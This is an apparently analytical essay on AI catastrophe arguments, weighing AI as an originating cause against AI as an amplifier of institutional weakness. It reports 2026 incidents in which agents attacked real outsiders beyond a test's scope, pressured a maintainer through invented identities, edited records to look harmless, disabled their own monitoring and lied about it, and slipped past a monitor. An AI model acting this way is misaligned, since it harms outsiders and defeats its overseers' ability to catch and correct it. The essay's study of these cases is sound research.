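The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network in July 2026 and ran it 122 times. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. In ten of the runs, agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

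In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm.

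These runs are good evidence for the premise that systems can pursue a goal with little direction, but they give more limited support to the misalignment premise. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish the exercise it had been set, so its overall goal was the one its users intended. Tricking a stranger into accepting malicious code was an intermediate aim that nobody had given it. The case resembles instrumental convergence more than the mistaken final goals Bostrom describes.

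Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it honestly believed this, its behaviour would be less worrying than if it were indifferent to real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tested whether it had made this mistake. Long-running agents rely on written summaries of their earlier work, so the researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection or questioned it directly.

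After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its bad arguments about the maintainer all supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was completing the task, although their evidence about the cause is indirect.

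They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises, each with an outside party that the model was not supposed to target.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in other runs for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
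| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because that model mostly held back when it expected an attack to be impractical.

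Other companies' agents and other tests have produced similar cases. The newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July, and that OpenAI said in August it would slow its model development while overhauling its research and training systems. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). One agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

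In two later cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases may be more relevant to the takeover argument than the Medicare breach, because a system that weakens monitoring makes its next mistake harder to catch.

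The evidence does not suggest that most present systems aim to cause harm. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judged most current language models fairly well aligned and worried mainly about future ones. The incidents of 2026 are compatible with that judgment. In them, capable systems crossed limits while doing assigned work. That is enough to take the misalignment premise seriously, but it is far from showing that a system had a lasting plan to gain power.

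### Could they defeat competent institutions?

This premise has the least direct evidence. Mythos 5 could not get one piece of code past a cautious maintainer. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, the UK incident had small real-world effects, did not spread widely and ended when people intervened. AISI staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations. But if such misalignment did exist, the company thought its defences were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

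In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, examined these arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

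If METR is right, we can learn little from the summer of 2026 about how institutions would cope with stronger systems, because institutions that can contain weak systems may not be able to contain stronger ones. Low risk in July would be consistent with a future in which sound institutions contain advanced AI and with one in which they fail.

Limited capability is also not a lasting protection. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August after finding significant progress in hacking and agentic coding. The AISI tests also suggest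 that a model's ability can affect its conduct. Models that refrain mainly because an attack looks impractical may attack more often as they become better at attacking.

Detection can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues report that an automated monitor at Anthropic would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident there, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. So an institution could read a system's reasoning diligently and still draw the wrong conclusion.

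Even so, finding flaws in software and fooling a monitor fall far short of defeating a state. A government has police, armies, courts and physical control of buildings, none of which intelligence alone provides. To take over, a system would probably need to obtain money, machines and human helpers, and keep them once people noticed. Defenders of the argument reply that a much more capable system would anticipate these obstacles and avoid notice until it was too late. That may be true, but the evidence from 2026 can't confirm it, because no system that capable has been available to test.

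### The human part in each incident

Every well-documented incident also involved a human decision or mistake. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had set up no live monitoring for the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as necessary for success. AISI admits that it accepted the risks of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider them quickly enough as the models improved.

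*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet, so these cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than AISI's. Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the company later retreated from that letter.

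The letter presented misconfiguration as an alternative to misalignment, but an incident can need both, just as Mackie's house fire needed both the short-circuit and the inflammable material. AISI's 122 runs make it possible to separate the two a little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models did so in none of the 44 runs they had between them.

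All the models had internet access and none had its usual filters, so AISI's decisions alone can't explain why the results differed so much. The comparison is imperfect because some models may have been unable to take these actions rather than disinclined to, and the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally. Still, either cutting off internet access or using a better-behaved model would have prevented most of these actions. The model and its setup therefore seem to have caused them together, which counts against treating AI as the only cause.

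People's view of the cause also depends on what they consider normal. Before July 2026 evaluators commonly allowed internet access, so the agent's behaviour was the abnormal part. AISI has since tightened its rules. If another laboratory now leaves a similar connection open, people will be more inclined to blame the laboratory, even if the agent does the same thing.

### How sound is "sound"?

One reply to this objection is that no realistic institution is free of such lapses. AISI was a specialist body for finding dangerous behaviour, and its staff still misjudged the risk. If a society is "sound" only when nobody ever misconfigures a computer or relies on an outdated assumption, no society has ever been sound. Every society would then count as fragile, so the claim that AI endangers only fragile societies would be true by definition and would not be reassuring.

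The reply goes too far if it treats every lapse as proof that institutions can't cope, because a resilient institution can make mistakes as long as it recovers from them. By that standard AISI did fairly well. General security monitoring caught what its exercise had missed, and staff then stopped the runs and told the people affected. The maintainer's refusal was part of the same resilience. AISI was less satisfied, and said that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance.

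A fairer standard for a well-run society would allow ordinary lapses at the rate found in well-run organizations, with that rate set before any disaster. The test is then whether AI could turn one of those lapses into a catastrophe. Systems like Mythos 5 have so far not been able to, but a system that could hide, copy itself and resist correction might, because people would have no chance to learn from the first failure.

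The number of runs also matters, because a standard that looks nearly perfect for a single run may be inadequate for hundreds of millions. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own four. Suppose, for illustration, that a very careful organization makes a serious lapse in one run per million. It would make about 480 lapses in that many runs. If each lapse had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past every other defence, the chance of at least one complete failure would be about 38%. This is not a forecast, since most AI work is far less dangerous than a hacking test and organizations can improve after near misses.

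Competitive haste is harder to classify than a misconfigured computer. Mowshowitz quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who complained that Anthropic had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give adequate assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a responsible company has far more influence on its rivals if it stays at the frontier. This could be called a failure of institutions, since a well-governed society would not leave safety to companies in a race, but companies race partly because advanced AI promises such large rewards. Northcott's rule is to assess each cause against the situation when it occurred. Under that rule, a regulator that was understaffed before the first agents appeared is an existing weakness, while haste created by the prospect of advanced AI is part of AI's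 effect.

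## AI as an amplifier: old weaknesses in software and politics

The agents that attacked outsiders during hacking tests in 2026 could reach them only because somebody had left an internet connection open. People who see AI as an amplifier expect most of its dangers to follow this pattern, with AI making an existing weakness matter. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) gives a very general version of this argument. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and describes advanced systems as "powerful amplifiers of human strategies, incentives, and institutional incoherence".

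Incoherence here means that societies pursue conflicting aims, such as economic growth and environmental protection, or national independence and global cooperation. On this view, people got away with this for most of history because information moved slowly and nobody had the power to do much with a bad decision. The damage was usually local and gradual, and people could undo some of it. AGI would remove this margin of error by speeding up decisions and tying economic and political systems more closely together. It could therefore be dangerous without creating any new conflict.

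Some examples are older than today's AI. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another within milliseconds sent American share prices plunging and briefly left the market short of buyers. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty had time to decide that the report was a false alarm, which he would not have had if the response had been automatic.

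Calling AI the amplifier of a particular harm means claiming that the weakness existed before AI, that AI made it cheaper or faster to exploit, and that a sound institution would have coped with the same AI. The last claim matters most, because the first two can also be true of an originating cause. A newly invented key that opened every lock, for example, would let burglars exploit a weakness locks had always had, but careful householders would be robbed along with careless ones.

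Sornette and colleagues give this last claim less support than their language suggests. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and they conclude that no society has a coherent set of aims. But if incoherence is the weakness that AGI amplifies, then every society is in danger. The test for an amplifier set out earlier compares fragile societies with sound ones, and by that test AGI would look more like an originating cause. Their argument fits the test better if soundness means the ability to adapt quickly, and they do say that the outcome depends on this ability.

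They also accept that amplification can stabilize. When everyone gets the same tool for a well-defined task, the strongest lose some of their lead. They doubt this will happen in economics or geopolitics, where a few actors usually find the new uses first. Codebreaking is closer to the well-defined case, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the defender.

### The HAWK signature scheme

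When a browser connects to a bank, it uses a digital signature to check that the website is genuine. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could forge most of the signatures now in use. In 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for additional schemes to resist such a computer. HAWK was a candidate from an international team that included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had survived two years of expert review.

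Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they did not know whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that could be found that way. One of the model's agents considered the idea and rejected it too early. Another worked it out, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack was real.

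For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of the scheme's appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. PostQuantum.com later reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had to replace HAWK because it had not been deployed.

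All three amplifier claims fit this case well. The symmetry was in the design from the start, AI made it much easier to find, and the review process limited the harm. NIST holds these competitions so that such flaws come out before anyone depends on a scheme. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. In a country that adopted new cryptography without open review, the same 60 hours of work could have exposed everyone who used it.

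The good outcome also depended on who found the flaw. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service might have kept the attack secret and waited for companies to adopt HAWK. NIST's process does not protect against a flaw that only an enemy knows about. Cheap AI can help attackers find such flaws, but it also lets reviewers search for them.

Reviewers also have to keep up with the attacks that AI finds. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run it. The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but that attack was far too slow to run. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects such checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography, as it already is for ordinary software bugs.

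The cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote about both results in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), was fairly optimistic. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says this is the perfect time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old public-key systems and can still choose among the new ones. His one exception is that AI might undermine all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on.

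### The outages of November 2026

Software already in use gives its owners less room for mistakes. A series of failures hit large organizations, most of them American, between 11 and 17 November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organization | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
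| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, by its own account |

The aviation failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. In a separate incident, hackers breached an unclassified CIA system.

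AI probably contributed to the NSA's outage indirectly. In October, AI helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since installing security fixes is a normal part of maintenance, but Clayton's statement is the only public evidence linking AI to any of the seven outages.

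If AI makes attacks more likely, organizations may be right to install software fixes with less testing, even though this causes more failures. Suppose that installing a fix at once has a 5% chance of breaking something, and that ten days of testing would cut this to 1%. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance per day of getting in through the unpatched flaw, waiting ten days adds about 1%, for a total risk of about 2%, so testing first is better. If AI raises the daily chance to 2%, waiting adds about 18%, so installing the fix at once is better. The organization makes the right decision both times, but its total risk rises from about 2% to 5%, and its chance of breaking something itself rises from 1% to 5%. These figures are invented, and the comparison treats an outage as being as bad as an attack.

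Better institutions would reduce the risk in this example but not remove it. An organization that could do the same testing in one day would face a risk of about 3%. Spare systems and manual procedures would also limit the harm when a fix went wrong. To measure this difference in practice, researchers would have to compare how often well-run and badly run organizations failed while fixing the same flaw. The November reports don't contain this comparison, and the NSA isn't an obvious example of an organization that lacks money or skilled staff.

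Some people see the outages mainly as evidence that the software is fragile. The security researcher Paulos Yibelo compares it to a house of cards in Oman Observer's *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026). In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) finds it scary that the outages were not attacks. If routine updates can ground a country's flights or delay a bank's payments, deliberate attacks could presumably do more. This supports the claim that the weakness existed before AI, but it doesn't show whether AI has yet made the failures more common.

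### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Researchers at each company had discovered them separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, the companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details.

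The companies did not name the affected systems. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), inferred from official advice that they were most likely 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a lot of internet traffic. He thought RSA, an older system, might be safe enough as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that both were affected. British officials confirmed the undisclosed discovery but agreed that it was no immediate threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

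A flaw in mathematics existed before the AI that found it, but it is not a sign that institutions were failing. Banks used elliptic curves because experts and standards bodies recommended them, and an inspector in 2025 would have approved. Well-run and badly run organizations both had this weakness.

Organizations differ in how fast they can replace vulnerable encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA advised organizations to list where they use vulnerable algorithms and to deal with equipment they cannot update. The agency treated the ability to replace cryptography as no less important than the strength of any one system. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline for changing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A security executive told Otto that critical infrastructure operators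 with little money and few staff would find it hardest to keep pace. If attackers strike after the well-funded organizations have changed over, the harm will fall mainly on the rest, as the amplifier argument predicts.

But a quick replacement was possible only because new standards were already available. Governments had spent years preparing them to protect against quantum computers, and they happened to work against this different danger too. Earlier in 2026, an executive order had moved the federal deadline for adopting them from 2035 to 2030. Without this work, even a very well-run bank would have had nothing to switch to in December.

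A hospital that changes its encryption tomorrow still can't protect records that someone copied last year, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read when they become able to. The new encryption standards may also have weaknesses. In separate research published that week, Anthropic weakened the mathematical case for two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method does not break either in practice, but Otto reports that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. If AI did break the replacements as well, Green's exception would apply, and responding quickly would make little difference.

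### Persuading voters

In politics, the amplifier argument is that voters were already open to manipulation and AI makes manipulating them cheap. AI can clearly persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

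| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

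The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When held to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. An argument's effect depended on the number of checkable claims in it, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This is close to what Sornette and colleagues fear. People have always been poor at spotting false claims in conversation, but an AI can make far more of them in fifteen minutes than a human persuader can.

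Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had practically vanished. AI also has to reach people before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Participants in a survey experiment have already agreed to receive the message, while other people can close the window.

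*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who haven't agreed to a debate. In the study, 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot, and a third used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

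The study concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument. It covered one policy and one method, so it doesn't rule out other routes, such as a campaign that gets voters to start the conversation themselves. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election if a widely used chatbot produced it across a whole electorate, but only the few people who control such a chatbot could bring this about.

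Evidence from real politics is also thin. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence that AI persuasion works outside research studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. A successful covert campaign would be hard to detect, so this absence is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment.

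### Does low trust make AI more persuasive?

If AI amplifies political fragility, it should have a larger effect where people distrust their institutions. The research from 2025 and 2026 is closely related but does not establish whether it does.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 characteristics of the audience. Two made a clear difference. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, and among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for those who knew more). Ignorance of an issue is a weakness that existed before AI, so the second result looks a little like amplification. But an amplifier should have hardly any effect where the weakness is absent, and AI kept most of its lead among well-informed people.

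Comparisons between countries are no clearer. Brewminate describes experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate before national elections. The chatbots moved opposing voters' ratings of the candidate by about 2 to 4 points in the United States and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. Canadians generally report more trust in other people than Americans do, and Poles less, so trust doesn't explain this pattern. A simpler explanation is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Donald Trump.

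One version of the amplifier argument is that AI will harden existing divisions by telling people they are right. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment that tested this. Chatbots made people less confident in their views on housing, immigration and the economy for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no effect when the chatbots were instructed to make people more confident. These results don't show whether a public with less confidence in its opinions is easier or harder to govern.

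These experiments measured only opinions or donations, so it is also hard to tell what difference sound institutions would have made. In a healthy democracy, opponents have months to answer a false claim, officials count the votes honestly, and the losers give up power. AI might persuade many people there without causing a disaster. In a country where the losers are ready to fight, a small shift in a close election could start a civil conflict. That is a plausible case of amplification, but none of these studies measured what happened after a vote, much as the studies of print measured conversion rather than bloodshed.

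### When a tolerable weakness becomes fatal

The amplifier argument depends on telling old weaknesses from new ones, which is difficult when speed or cost changes greatly. Suppose a town's water company has several known flaws in its computers. Exploiting them would cost a criminal $200,000 in skilled labour, and the criminal could hope for a ransom of only $50,000, so nobody tries. The company sensibly spends its small budget on replacing old pipes. Then AI cuts the cost of the attack to $5,000. The flaws are the same, but they are now dangerous. If we say the company was fragile all along, we are judging it by a standard that AI created.

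Warnings issued in 2026 about cyberattacks described this kind of change. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare, because AI was making advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement by intelligence bodies that also gave a timeline of months and called for "reassessing long-standing trade-offs". Many of those trade-offs were reasonable when organizations made them.

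Sornette and colleagues describe the same process, in which inconsistencies people once tolerated can become "destabilizing or even lethal". They present this as amplification. Someone who regards AI as an originating cause could agree with their description and add that the technology is what made the inconsistencies lethal. Similarly, the Church had lived with its abuses, and survived Jan Hus, before printers began selling cheap pamphlets.

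A defender of the amplifier position can reply that organizations still differ. If some water companies withstand cheap attacks and others don't, the difference between them is real, even if it didn't matter ten years earlier. This reply holds as long as some companies do withstand the attacks. It would be reasonable to judge a company by what a competent organization of the same kind could achieve with the same warning.

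How much warning an organization gets also depends on the technology. An organization that could comfortably change its cryptography in ten years might fail to do it in ten months, so the same institutions could be sound if AI improved slowly and fragile if it improved fast. The weaknesses announced in December may test this. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own systems by mid-2027, and US federal agencies have until 2030. If attackers first exploit the weaknesses in 2029, the victims will mostly be organizations that were slow to act, but if they do so in early 2027, the victims will also include many that started as soon as the NSA told them to.

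## AI as a cause of institutional decay

A water company that ignores warnings about its encryption was probably fragile before AI arrived. But AI could also make a careful company fragile. Suppose a careful company adopts an AI system that runs its pumps well. Over ten years, the engineers who could run the pumps by hand retire without training replacements. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the company can no longer cope with a failure it could once have handled. In this kind of institutional erosion, AI creates the fragility that makes later shocks dangerous.

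Kasirzadeh builds a general theory of catastrophe around this possibility. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She contrasts this with a sudden, decisive takeover. The disruptions come from many AI systems, none of which has to be very powerful. She compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

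### How ordinary use could damage an institution

Law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) describe in *How AI Destroys Institutions* how the damage could start inside courts, universities, newspapers and local government. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as medicine, which organizations such as hospitals put into practice. They argue that AI harms institutions even "if it is used according to its design". In their view, then, the harm does not depend on criminals or misaligned systems, and making AI more obedient would not prevent it.

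The first mechanism is the loss of expertise. When an experienced employee hands over a job, the successor learns how to do it and adapts that knowledge to new circumstances. If software takes over instead, nobody learns the job, and the remaining staff get less practice. The software still makes mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey mention Elsa, a system that the US Food and Drug Administration uses in its approval process and that has reportedly invented studies. It takes experienced people to notice such errors, but an agency that uses such a system has less reason to train them.

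AI can also cut decision-making short by removing the chances that healthy institutions give people to question a rule or make an exception. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000 in back taxes from officials who can't explain how their AI system calculated the amount but assume it is right. They also cite a real case from the Netherlands, where a government system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud.

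The Dutch case gives some support to the view that AI causes institutional decay, because the Netherlands is well governed by most measures and the injustice still went on for years. But Dutch law also made parents repay a whole year's childcare allowance over small mistakes, so a harsh rule and a faulty system both caused the damage. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, which suggests that Dutch institutions were slow to correct themselves but had not lost the ability to do so.

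The third mechanism is isolation. People learn to handle disagreement by dealing with one another, and they get less practice with a chatbot that flatters them. AI can also lower colleagues' respect for each other. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 42% came to see the sender as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. The survey did not measure whether their organizations performed any worse.

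These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is far too weak to support Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their claim that AI can recombine existing ideas but rarely produces original ones is also out of date, because in 2026 a model found the flaw in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed. Better AI may strengthen their point about expertise, since managers have less reason to train beginners when the software is excellent. Yet trained researchers still had to check the same model's attack on weakened AES.

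### When institutions no longer need people

An institution could also keep working efficiently but stop serving the public. This is the main concern of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). The paper argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need people to function and so tend to serve them. It argues that both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking.

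A government that depends on income tax and human soldiers has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders care little about them. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies and machines did most of the policing, it would have less reason to do so. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring the public.

Political scientists have made a similar argument about governments that depend on oil revenue. Some oil states are harsh dictatorships, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. If AI wealth works like oil wealth, institutions that are sound when it arrives may survive it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Norway's government still needed Norwegian workers, and a government with advanced AI might need far fewer.

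*Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, adds that these changes may reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and both affect the economy. People's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would be an existential catastrophe even if no AI system attacked anyone. However, an AI-run administration might absorb shocks very well, so the loss of influence counts as institutional erosion only if a sound institution must also answer to the people it serves.

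The economist Samuel Hammond expects new technology to change political systems. "Technological regime changes precede institutional regime changes", he says in an interview reported by NAB Amplify, a media-industry publication. His main example is the printing press, which he says led to civil wars and eventually to the modern nation-state. He notes that the King James Bible appeared in 1611, about thirty years before the English Civil War. In his view, information technology is not inherently destabilizing but becomes so when it changes faster than institutions can adapt.

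The order of events is weak evidence of causation here, because England had had a printing press since 1476 and everything that happened there in the seventeenth century came after it. Politics also affected printing. English news pamphlets multiplied after 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced the king's control of the press and royal authority was already collapsing. Hammond's example also ends with stronger states, so even if he is right about the sequence, the decay of one set of institutions may be part of building another.

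### How separate harms could combine

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks whether several lesser harms could together amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that power stays divided among many governments, companies and other groups, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit the way the paperclip system does. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and that people use it almost everywhere. He does not defend these assumptions, but they let him examine whether disaster could develop without starting from a sudden takeover.

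His model makes three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. His candidates include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them have to happen.
- INTERACTION: These harms will be much worse together than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: The combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

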